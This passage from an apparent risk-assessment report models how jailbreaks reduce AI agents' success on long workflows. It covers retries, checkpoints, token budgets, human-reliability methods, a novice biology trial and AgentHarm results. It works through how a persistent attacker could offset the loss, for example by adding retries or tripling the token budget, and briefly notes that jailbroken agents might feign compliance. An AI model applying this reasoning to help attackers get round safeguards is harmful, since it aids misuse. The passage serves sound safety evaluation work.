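An error that nobody notices cannot be repaired, even if the fix would be easy. An intruder, for example, may never learn that an alarm has gone off. Other errors become apparent only at the end of the workflow, when the product does not work. An attacker who relies on the agent for expertise will have difficulty catching such mistakes. The jailbreak tax may therefore reduce performance more in work where feedback is slow, such as biology, than in programming, where a failed test can reveal an error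 within seconds.

Irreversible errors limit how much repair can help. If 10% of errors in the running example are irreversible and the agent repairs all the others, it completes the workflow 94% of the time without the jailbreak and 89% with it.

Published repair rates probably overstate how often agents could repair their errors in a real attack. In 92 of the 95 failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system. Most of the other evidence also comes from test environments, where no defender reacts and researchers can undo the damage by resetting the system.

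## Restarts, saved progress and larger budgets

An agent that can't repair an error in a task may still be able to restart it. How much this helps depends on what the user needs. A company that has an agent process refunds needs almost every refund to be right, and a second attempt doesn't undo a payment to the wrong customer. An attacker who wants to steal one set of files may need only one attempt to succeed.

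Suppose that each attempt at a whole workflow succeeds with probability P, independently of the others. Then over m attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ

An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt works will need 1/P attempts on average. In the running example, P is 55% without the jailbreak and 29% with it, so the average rises from 1.8 attempts to 3.4, a factor of about 1.9. Without the jailbreak, four attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. With it, reaching about the same chance takes nine. The jailbreak tax therefore increases the number of attempts this attacker needs but doesn't prevent success.

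### Starting over or saving progress

Starting over throws away every step that went right. An agent that saves its progress after each successful step has a checkpoint to return to, so a failure costs it only one step. A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and a workflow of n steps takes:

expected number of step attempts = n / p

The table compares the two approaches for a 30-step workflow. The third column assumes the agent notices each error immediately and abandons the run.

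| Per-step success | Runs needed when starting over | Steps attempted when starting over | Steps attempted with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.8 | 42 | 30.6 |
| 96% | 3.4 | 60 | 31.3 |
| 95% | 4.7 | 73 | 31.6 |
| 90% | 23.6 | 226 | 33.3 |

When per-step success falls from 95% to 90%, the number of runs increases fivefold, but the number of step attempts rises by less than 6%. If errors are detected only at the end of a run, starting over takes even more steps, 55 for the first row and 708 for the last.

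If a jailbroken model keeps a fraction r of its original success rate at each step, an attacker who restarts an n-step task after every failure needs 1/rⁿ times as many runs on average. An attacker with perfect checkpoints needs 1/r times as many step attempts, so a 2% loss per step adds about 2% to the work whether the task has 30 steps or 3,000.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use two-part tasks to explain why starting over wastes work. One run may solve only the first part and another only the second, leaving the task unsolved in both. If each part succeeds half the time, three full runs have a 58% chance of including one that gets both parts right. An attacker who could keep correct parts from different runs would have a 77% chance of finishing the task, because each part would only need to come out right in at least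 one of the three runs.

The jailbreak increases the number of step attempts more when checkpoints are further apart. If the agent tests and saves its work only after every fifth step, the number rises from 33 to 37, an increase of 11%. With a checkpoint after every tenth step, the increase is 23%.

### When saved progress is wrong

Checkpoints work only if the agent can restore the saved state and can tell whether a step succeeded. Failures must also vary from one try to the next, because an agent that lacks a fact it needs for a step may fail that step on every retry. The million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved met all these conditions, and they used a vote to test each move.

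Liu and colleagues analyse an agent that retries a step until a result passes a check, keeps the first result that passes, and gives up after m rejections. The agent can fail by running out of retries or by accepting a wrong result. If each attempt has a chance q of rejection, and a share a of the accepted results are wrong, the chance of getting through n steps with every result right is:

chance of completing the workflow = [(1 − qᵐ)(1 − a)]ⁿ

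Extra retries make qᵐ smaller but leave a unchanged, because the check is as likely to pass a wrong result on the tenth attempt as on the first. With unlimited retries, the formula becomes (1 − a)ⁿ. This is the product rule again, applied only to wrongly accepted steps instead of all failed ones.

The effect can be small if the check is very good. In a hypothetical case from Liu and colleagues, an agent must complete 100 steps and gets up to 12 tries at each. The check rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. The agent completes the task more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

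Suppose the check in the running example passes every correct step and catches 90% of wrong steps. With unlimited retries, the agent completes the workflow 94% of the time without the jailbreak and 88% with it. If the check catches only half of wrong steps, these rates fall to 74% and 54%. As with repairs, the loss is larger if the jailbreak also weakens the agent's own checks.

Weaker models also seem to make more errors that checks miss. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and then ran a much more thorough set. Programs that had passed the basic tests were wrong more often when they came from less capable models. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with an unlimited number of tries. If a jailbroken model behaves like a weaker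 one, retries will not recover all of its lost ability when the check is poor. The models in this experiment are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the limit applies to any model whose work gets an imperfect check.

Simple signs of success can be very poor checks of whether an agent completed its task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. In 81% of about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had made a change and finished normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. An attacker who relied on these signs would have accepted most of the failures as finished work.

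### Success once and success every time

Evaluators have separate measures for what an attacker needs and what a business needs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k do. Evaluators estimate both from a set of more than k runs. If an agent solved a task in two of ten runs, 78% of the possible groups of five runs contain at least one success, and none contains five successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that it mainly reports pass@k when it tests models before release. Pass@k is more relevant to misuse, as long as the attacker can recognise the successful attempt.

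Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. These are the results for three of their models:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did about equally well on a single attempt, but retrying helped Kimi-K3 on many more tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and 147 on none, so retrying made a difference on only 129. If it had had an independent 58% chance on every attempt, it would have solved practically every task at least once, and its chance of solving any given task all 20 times would have been about one in 50,000. For Kimi-K3, retrying made a difference on 408 tasks. An attacker who could make 20 attempts would therefore do better with Kimi-K3,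 although a business would do better with GPT-6 Astra.

The formula for repeated attempts fails here because attempts at the same task share causes of failure, such as a rule that the model always misreads. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. A small DeepSeek model got 14% of a set of multiplication problems right on the first attempt. If it had had a 14% chance on every problem, it would have solved over 99% of them within 32 attempts each, but it solved 84%.

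A jailbreak's effect therefore depends on whether it adds occasional slips or makes some tasks impossible. In the running example, ten attempts under the jailbreak give a 97% chance of success if every workflow has the same 29% chance. If the model instead always completes 29% of workflows and never completes the others, ten attempts are no better than one. Between these extremes, the average success rate underestimates how many attempts the agent needs. If the jailbroken agent has a 50% chance on half of the workflows and about a 9% chance on the rest, its average is still 29%, but it needs 6.7 attempts on average, compared with 3.4 if every workflow had a 29% chance. Two jailbreaks with the same measured tax could leave a persistent attacker with very different abilities. Testers would have to run each task several times with and without the jailbreak to tell them apart.

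Unreliability in ordinary use is also weak evidence that an agent can't be misused. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of its measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. Consistency is highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and lowest when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time would be a poor choice for processing refunds, but ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

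### Larger budgets

An attacker can let each attempt run longer instead of making more of them. In 2026, AISI measured how much this helps by raising the limit on the total tokens an agent could read and write during a task.

In March, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a set of hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget went above 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

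AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed in July. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The gains seemed largest in areas such as programming, hacking and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader scores against doctors' criteria, no model improved when given more than the usual budget.

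*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind some of these results, found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on 12 hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. The gain was equally small on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, but there the budget rose only from the usual 16 million tokens to 30 million.

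Agents could also submit another answer after each attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, this raised scores by 25 percentage points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On HealthBench, agents without feedback often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would have done worse than the scores indicate.

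Even with feedback, 86% of the unsolved runs on the mathematics problems and 99% of those on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept submitting roughly the same wrong answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Restarting can sometimes break this pattern. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten short runs instead of using it for one long run, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from the split, and on the mathematics problems the three newest did worse with ten short runs.

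These results suggest that an attacker could use more tokens to recover some of the capability a jailbreak removes. In AISI's July estimates, 20 times as many tokens gave a horizon seven times as long. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes about three times as many tokens, so an attacker could triple the budget to offset a jailbreak that halved the horizon. This is a guess, because AISI did not measure how jailbroken agents respond to larger budgets. Extra tokens might help less if the jailbreak damaged the agent's ability to check its work, and a jailbreak that required long encoded messages would use up part of the budget.

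### What failed attempts cost

Token costs alone would hardly deter an attacker from restarting. In AISI's March tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 per attempt, an attacker in the running example who started over after each failure would spend about $18 without the jailbreak and $34 with it.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when each attempt's budget is too small for most tasks, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal error. Wang, Wen and colleagues add that the total must include the work of recovering from failures and reviewing results. If an expert needs a day to check whether each run worked, the jailbreak raises the expert's time from 1.8 days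 to 3.4. For an attacker with little expertise, this checking is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of the tokens.

Some failures also make the next attempt harder. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of earlier attempts. An attacker analysing a file on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live system may lock an account, block the attacker or start logging more activity after a failed attempt, so the attacker may get only one good try. Each failed attempt also gives the model's developer another chance to notice and ban the attacker's account.

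Suppose that each failure has a chance b of ending the whole campaign. An attacker who starts over after every other failure then succeeds eventually with probability:

chance of eventual success = P / (P + b(1 − P))

With checkpoints, the same formula applies to each step, with p in place of P, and the results multiply across the 30 steps. In the running example:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Starting over, without the jailbreak | Starting over, with the jailbreak | Checkpoints, without the jailbreak | Checkpoints, with the jailbreak |
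|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 94% |
| 20% | 86% | 68% | 88% | 78% |
| 50% | 71% | 45% | 74% | 54% |
| 100% | 55% | 29% | 55% | 29% |

The jailbreak tax makes little difference to an attacker with checkpoints when failures are rarely fatal, but if every failure is fatal, checkpoints are useless and the attacker again needs 30 correct steps in a row. Good detection therefore stops some attacks and also makes the jailbreak tax matter more. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that assessments of hacking agents probably now need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests are more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. But a test without defenders can't measure b, so it can't show how much a jailbreak would reduce an attacker's chance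 of success against a defended network.

Time and materials limit retries even when nobody is watching. An attacker with a deadline can run several agents at once, but not if the task depends on a single system that they would all disturb. In laboratory work, each attempt can take weeks, and the materials may run out. An attacker with enough materials for three attempts at the running example would have a 91% chance of success without the jailbreak and 65% with it.

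## Methods for quantifying human error

Nuclear engineers had to deal with errors in long procedures decades before AI agents existed. An operator responding to a reactor leak may have to take dozens of actions in order, including some that a colleague can check and some that can't be undone. Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for estimating how often people will make mistakes in work like this. Analysts combine these estimates with the failure rates of pumps and valves to calculate how likely the plant is to have a serious accident. They also use these methods in aviation, healthcare, railways and offshore engineering.

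These methods could treat a jailbreak as a performance shaping factor, which is a condition, such as stress or poor instructions, that multiplies the chance of error. A jailbreak that raises the error rate from 2% to 4% would have a factor of 2. This is only an analogy, because the numbers in these methods describe people, and there is no evidence that working conditions affect a language model's errors in the same way. The arithmetic still applies, though, and it covers two failures that share a cause, which the earlier formulas mostly left out.

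### THERP

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and colleagues developed it in the 1960s at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, where they were collecting data on mistakes in assembling nuclear weapons. A US reactor safety study applied it to power plants in 1975. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the method in draft, and the final version followed in 1983.

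Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, divide the work into 12 stages. The analyst visits the plant, has operators talk or walk through the task, and breaks it into separate actions. Each action gets a nominal error probability, which is the handbook's best estimate for that kind of action under ordinary conditions. The analyst then adjusts it for performance shaping factors and for dependence between actions, and gives credit for recovery, the chance that someone catches the error in time. Leaving dependence aside, the result for one action is:

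uncorrected error = nominal error probability × shaping factors × chance that recovery fails

This is the residual error formula again, with the working conditions as a separate term.

In the running example, the nominal error probability is 2% and the jailbreak doubles it to 4%. Suppose a second agent, working under the same jailbreak, checks every step and overlooks an error as often as the first agent makes one. If the two fail independently, an error goes uncorrected in 0.04% of steps (2% of 2%) without the jailbreak and 0.16% (4% of 4%) with it. The pair completes the 30-step workflow 99% of the time without the jailbreak and 95% with it.

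The final handbook also assigns a factor of 2 to a heavy workload when experienced staff follow a procedure step by step. The factor is 5 when they must interpret a changing situation. Jailbreaks also seem to damage reasoning more than recall, so a single factor for every step may be wrong. If the jailbreak doubled errors on 25 steps and multiplied them by 5 on the other five, an agent without a checker would complete the workflow 21% of the time, compared with 29% if errors doubled on all 30 steps.

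### Dependence between steps

A checker who shares the first person's misunderstanding will probably miss the resulting error. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence. In the equations below, N is the probability that the second person or step would fail if it were independent of the first. The percentages come from applying the equations to the agent and its checker.

| Dependence | Chance of a second failure after a first | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak | Success over 30 steps without | Success over 30 steps with |
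|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 2.0% | 4.0% | 99% | 95% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6.9% | 8.8% | 96% | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 16.0% | 17.7% | 91% | 81% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 51% | 52% | 74% | 53% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 29% |

At moderate dependence, the jailbreak tax barely affects checking. The chance that the checker misses an error rises only from 16.0% to 17.7%, because most misses come from the shared cause, not the checker's own error rate. The tax still doubles the first agent's errors, so uncorrected errors rise by a factor of 2.2, compared with 4 if the two agents failed independently.

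An attacker could use a model that isn't jailbroken as the checker, but at moderate dependence this raises the success rate only from 81% to 82%. Making the checker independent while leaving it jailbroken raises the rate to 95%. A different model that never sees the encoded messages might be both more independent and more accurate, and the added independence would probably help more than the added accuracy.

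The equations also give the chance of failing a step after succeeding at the previous one. At moderate dependence, this chance is 6N/7, slightly below N, and the jailbreak still doubles it. If every step had moderate dependence on the one before and nobody checked the work, the agent would complete all 30 steps 59% of the time without the jailbreak and 35% with it. It would therefore retain 59% of its original success rate, slightly more than the 54% for independent steps. Dependence reduces the jailbreak's effect on checkers and backups but does little to protect a workflow in which every step must succeed the first time.

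The handbook has a doubling rule for emergencies. If an operator under extreme stress and short of time tries to correct an error and fails, the analyst doubles the error probability for the next attempt, and keeps doubling it with each failed attempt until failure is certain. An agent that starts with an error probability of 4% instead of 2% is in effect one failed attempt further along. The rule resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in language models, but an agent can often avoid the effect of its earlier mistakes by starting a fresh session, which an operator in an emergency can't do.

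### HEART

A THERP analysis takes a lot of time and detail. In 1986, Jerry Williams introduced a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst matches the task to one of a few generic types, each with a nominal error probability, instead of breaking it into small actions. A routine, well-practised task that needs little skill has a nominal error probability of 2%, the same as a step in the running example.

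The analyst then picks from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of the maximum effect applies in the case at hand:

error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1] × …

with one bracket for every condition that applies.

Information overload, which has a multiplier of 6, may be the condition that most resembles a long, encoded jailbreak. If the analyst judges that a fifth of the full effect applies, the adjusted multiplier is (6 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 2, and the error probability is 4%.

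The result depends on that choice of a fifth. An analyst who chose a tenth would get an error probability of 3% and a 40% chance of completing the workflow, while one who chose two fifths would get 6% and 16%. HEART also gives a range of 0.7% to 4.5% for the nominal error probability of this type of task, so the jailbroken agent's 4% falls within the method's uncertainty about a worker in normal conditions.

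Bell and Williams report in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* that analysts have used HEART for 30 years in industries from rail to healthcare, although Williams had little human-factors data when he created it. The two reviewed thousands of later papers to check the method's basis.

### SPAR-H

HEART's formula can give error probabilities above 100%. For example, a complex task with a nominal error probability of 16% comes out at 176% under a condition that multiplies that probability by 11. SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, includes a correction for this.

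SPAR-H starts from only two nominal values, 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. It then applies eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. If fewer than three of these are worse than normal, the analyst simply multiplies. If three or more are, the analyst uses this formula, where N is the nominal probability and F is the product of the factors:

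error probability = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

In SPAR-H, moderate complexity doubles the nominal error probability for a diagnosis from 1% to 2%. Treating the jailbreak as another factor of 2 gives 4% by simple multiplication, or 3.9% (0.04 divided by 1.02) by the formula. The difference is tiny here but grows with the error rate. If a model fails at a step 60% of the time, doubling its errors would give 120%, while the formula gives 75%.

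The formula multiplies the odds of an error, which are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. This may describe a jailbreak's effect across easy and hard steps better than the two simple assumptions used earlier, that it removes a fixed share of successes or multiplies errors by a fixed amount. However, a single shaping factor for "jailbroken" would hide most of the variation between tasks. In the results from Zhu and colleagues for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the jailbreaks multiplied the odds of an error by 1 on ProtocolQA, 1.2 on WMDP Bio and VCT Text, 1.8 on GPQA Diamond and about 12 on CloningScenarios.

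The choice of factors causes problems for human tasks too. Groth (2009) points out in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* that methods use anywhere from a few factors to more than 50. The factors nearly always overlap, yet few methods correct for this. For example, an analyst could count a long encoded jailbreak as complexity, poor instructions and stress. If each factor doubled the error rate, the 2% error rate would become 16% by multiplication, or 14% with SPAR-H's formula, which keeps the result below 100% but doesn't correct for double counting.

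Multiplying the factors may be wrong. The NRC has since built another family of methods, IDHEAS, based on a large review of published data about human error. One of them, IDHEAS-ECA, adds the increases from most factors instead of multiplying them, so three conditions that each double a 2% error rate raise it to 8%, not 16%. The commission paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for combining them this way. Dependence is still used, and later NRC guidance on SPAR-H makes it one of the five steps of the calculation.

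### How accurate the estimates are

Bell and Swain acknowledge that THERP was based on little data. Most of its error probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and the uncertainty ranges come from judgement rather than statistics. Data on errors of interpretation and decision-making were especially scarce. Swain and Guttmann thought the numbers good enough to compare equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants.

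In the 1990s, the British researcher Barry Kirwan tested how accurate such estimates were. Thirty practitioners used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose actual error rates Kirwan knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the actual value, and only 38% were within a factor of 3, so the typical error was larger than the jailbreak's effect in the running example, which is a factor of 2. An estimate off by a factor of 3 would put the example's 2% error rate anywhere from 0.7% to 6%, and the chance of completing the workflow anywhere from 82% to 16%.

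Two larger studies compared predictions with the behaviour of real crews in simulators. In the first, an international study, teams of analysts using different methods predicted how 14 crews would handle simulated reactor accidents at the Halden research centre in Norway. No method was clearly the best, and estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of 10 or more. Differences between methods were hard to separate from differences between the analysts using them, so a second study, at a US plant's simulator, had more than one team apply each method. Teams using the same method still reached different estimates, largely because they disagreed about what the operators would find difficult.

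Small numbers of crews also limit what simulator studies can test. If 14 crews each have a 2% chance of getting an action wrong, there is a 75% chance that none will. With a 4% error rate, the chance is still 56%. Such studies can therefore show which actions are hard, but not whether a nominal error rate of 2% should be 4%.

Researchers can run the same step of an AI agent's task as often as they like, whereas human reliability analysts rely on tables and judgement because people can't repeat an accident a thousand times. About 1,100 runs of a step with a jailbreak and 1,100 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. Assessors of AI agents should use human reliability methods to decide which steps and conditions to measure, and take the error rates from tests.

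### From operators to AI agents

Few studies, if any, seem to apply these methods to the errors of AI agents. Researchers have instead used language models to analyse human error. *KRAIL* (2024) proposes a system in which a language model helps estimate the basic error probabilities for IDHEAS. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) uses teams of language-model agents to simulate human crews.

Simulating crews assumes that the models behave somewhat like people. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 behaved much like people in situations involving trust. This result is not evidence that models make the same mistakes as people, or that stress and heavy workloads raise models' error rates by the same factors as people's.

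Some assumptions behind the methods fit a jailbroken agent badly. Bell and Swain leave out sabotage and assume that everyone at the plant is trying to do what is best for it. A jailbroken agent may work for the attacker without reservation, or it may appear to comply while giving vague or incomplete help. The second kind is closer to a saboteur than to an operator who makes mistakes, and a performance shaping factor wouldn't describe it well.

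Dependence may also be stronger between agents than between people. Two copies of the same model have identical parameters and may misread an instruction in the same way, whereas two human operators differ in training and habits. In the voting experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, repeated answers from one small model rarely contained the same mistake. This is a partial counterexample, but the task was a simple puzzle with clear instructions.

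### Novices in a laboratory

THERP's standard figures assume qualified staff with at least six months in the job, but many of the people safeguards are meant to stop would be novices. In laboratory work, a person has to carry out the steps even if an AI system supplies the instructions, so human error adds to the model's errors.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of how well novices do such work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were separate and used harmless materials, so nobody made anything dangerous.

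Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions. Everyone could attempt each task as many times as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

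| Task | Success with the internet only | Success with language models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the last row, is that five of the 76 participants without language models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with four of the 77 with them. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for cell culture is close to significant. Participants with language models did get further into the tasks on average, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

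Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks underestimates how many participants complete the whole sequence. For the three core tasks, the product is 1.2% without language models, where the actual rate was more than five times as high, and 2.0% with them, where it was nearly three times as high. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who succeeded at virus production had already succeeded at cell culture. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between people, since a careful, persistent person is likely to do well on every task, and someone who drops out early fails several at once. A statistical model that gave each participant their own level of skill fitted the results much better than one that did not.

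The product rule still holds if each success rate counts only the people who succeeded at the preceding tasks. Without language models, 42 of 76 people succeeded at cell culture, nine of those 42 at virus production, and five of those nine at cloning. The success rate for cloning was 56% among people who had completed the other two tasks, compared with 18% for the whole group. With language models, the corresponding figures were 29% and 16%. An assessor who measured each task on a separate group of novices would miss this difference and greatly underestimate how many could complete all three.

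The trial also tests the compounding of gains rather than losses, because Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that small benefits would add up. They expected language models to raise the success rate from 53% to 58% on cell culture, from 58.5% to 85.5% on cloning and from 42% to 63% on virus production. Together, they expected these gains to raise completion of the sequence from 18.8% to 40.4%. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also expected completion to more than double, from 12% to 27%.

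The trial did not show this, but it was too small to rule it out. So few people completed the sequence that the true effect of language models could be anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range included no benefit.

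The cloning stage may have stopped gains at other stages from compounding. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with language models first requested materials sooner than the others, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. When users can't check the advice that one stage depends on, help with the other stages does little to help them complete the whole task.

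The trial did not directly measure the jailbreak tax, because none of its models was jailbroken. It compared full access to the models with no access, which is normally a much bigger change than a small loss of accuracy. If taking the models away made little difference to whether these novices finished, making the models 2% less accurate would probably have made even less difference. That conclusion applies to models from mid-2025 used by people with four hours of training in using them. If newer models help novices much more, the accuracy lost to a jailbreak could also hinder those novices more.

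## Tests of jailbroken agents on multi-step tasks

A direct way to test whether small losses add up is to compare an agent's performance on a multi-step task with and without a jailbreak. In a 2024 study, jailbroken agents did almost as well as usual on a set of short tasks, but in a 2026 study, a jailbroken agent doing open-ended research lost 40% of its score on average.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks covering 11 kinds of harm, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The tasks take an average of 3.5 tool functions, usually in a particular order because the agent needs the output of one to use the next. Every task has a harmless version with a similar structure. For example, one harmful task is to order a forged passport by email, and its harmless version is to report a lost passport to a consulate. The tools are simulated,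 so the agent never contacts anyone.

A program checks each run against a list of conditions, such as whether the email went to the right address, and gives partial credit if the agent meets only some of them. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether a message is on topic.

The researchers tried the same jailbreak on 15 models. To separate the quality of the work from refusals, they also averaged the scores over only the runs in which the agent did not refuse. These are the results for six of the models:

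| Model | Harmful tasks refused under the jailbreak | Score on the other harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that jailbroken agents keep their basic abilities. The average loss across all 15 models was 2.5%, and five models scored higher on the harmful tasks than on the harmless ones. Some of those gains are probably misleading. Claude 3 Opus refused 42% of the harmful tasks, and the ones it accepted may have been easier. The average loss was about 5% among the six models that refused fewer than 5% of the tasks.

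Three models rarely refused even without a jailbreak, so their scores with and without it can be compared more cleanly on the same harmful tasks. The jailbreak lowered the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1%, Mistral Large 2 by 3% and Mistral Small 2 by 4%.

These losses are small, but the tasks also have few steps. In the running example, the jailbreak removes about 2% of the successes at each step, which would add up to only 7% over 3.5 steps. GPT-4o's score was 6% lower on the harmful tasks. If each function call counts as a step and the loss continued at the same rate, its score would fall by 43% over 30 steps. A test this short can't distinguish a jailbreak that does no damage from one that would greatly reduce success on a long workflow.

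Partial credit also hides some of the loss. Suppose an agent in the running example stops at its first error and gets credit for each step it completed. The jailbreak would lower its average score from 74% to 56%, so it would keep 76% of its original score but only 54% of its original chance of finishing.

The tasks also gave agents a good chance to correct themselves. If an agent made up a file name, for example, the tool returned a message that the file did not exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues read through the runs and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo made up such details more often than GPT-4o and was less able to recover from the resulting errors. Later studies also found lower repair rates in weaker models. GPT-4o sometimes carried on with a harmful task but wrote a respectful message where the task called for an abusive one, which lowered its score without any loss of ability.

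When the researchers ran each task five times and kept the best result, jailbroken GPT-4o's score rose from 71% to 84%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65% to 80%, and Mistral Large 2's from 67% to 91%. For GPT-4o and Claude, part of the gain came from attempts that got past a refusal. Mistral Large 2 had refused nothing under the jailbreak in the main test, so its gain must come mostly from doing the tasks better. An attacker would get the full benefit only by recognising the best of the five attempts.

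Andriushchenko and colleagues caution that the tasks are relatively easy, that imitation tools make them easier still, and that completing them does not amount to a dangerous capability. The models tested are also two years old. AgentHarm is good evidence that an agent can stay coherent after a jailbreak, but weak evidence about how well it would do long or difficult work.

### A larger loss on open-ended research

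Zhu and colleagues tested nine of their 28 jailbreaks on harder work. For each jailbreak, an agent attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to search for information, hand parts of the work to other agents and combine the results into an answer. The model was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusals for the jailbreaks to overcome, so nearly all of the measured loss should come from the added difficulty of working under a jailbreak.

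The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Jailbreaking reduced that score by 40.0% on average, to about 35%. Zhu and colleagues put the same model's loss on single questions at 8–15%.

Losses varied widely around the average. One jailbreak lowered the agent's score by only 1.7% and another by 75.6%, while the remaining seven each lowered it by at least 10%. An attacker would prefer the jailbreak with the 1.7% loss, but that figure is uncertain. With 30 tasks, the standard error of the baseline score could be as large as 9 percentage points, and the smallest of nine noisy measurements is likely to understate the true loss.

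### Whether compounding explains the loss

The product rule can be run backwards to ask how many steps would turn the loss on one question into the loss on a whole task:

implied number of steps = ln(retention on the whole task) / ln(retention on one step)

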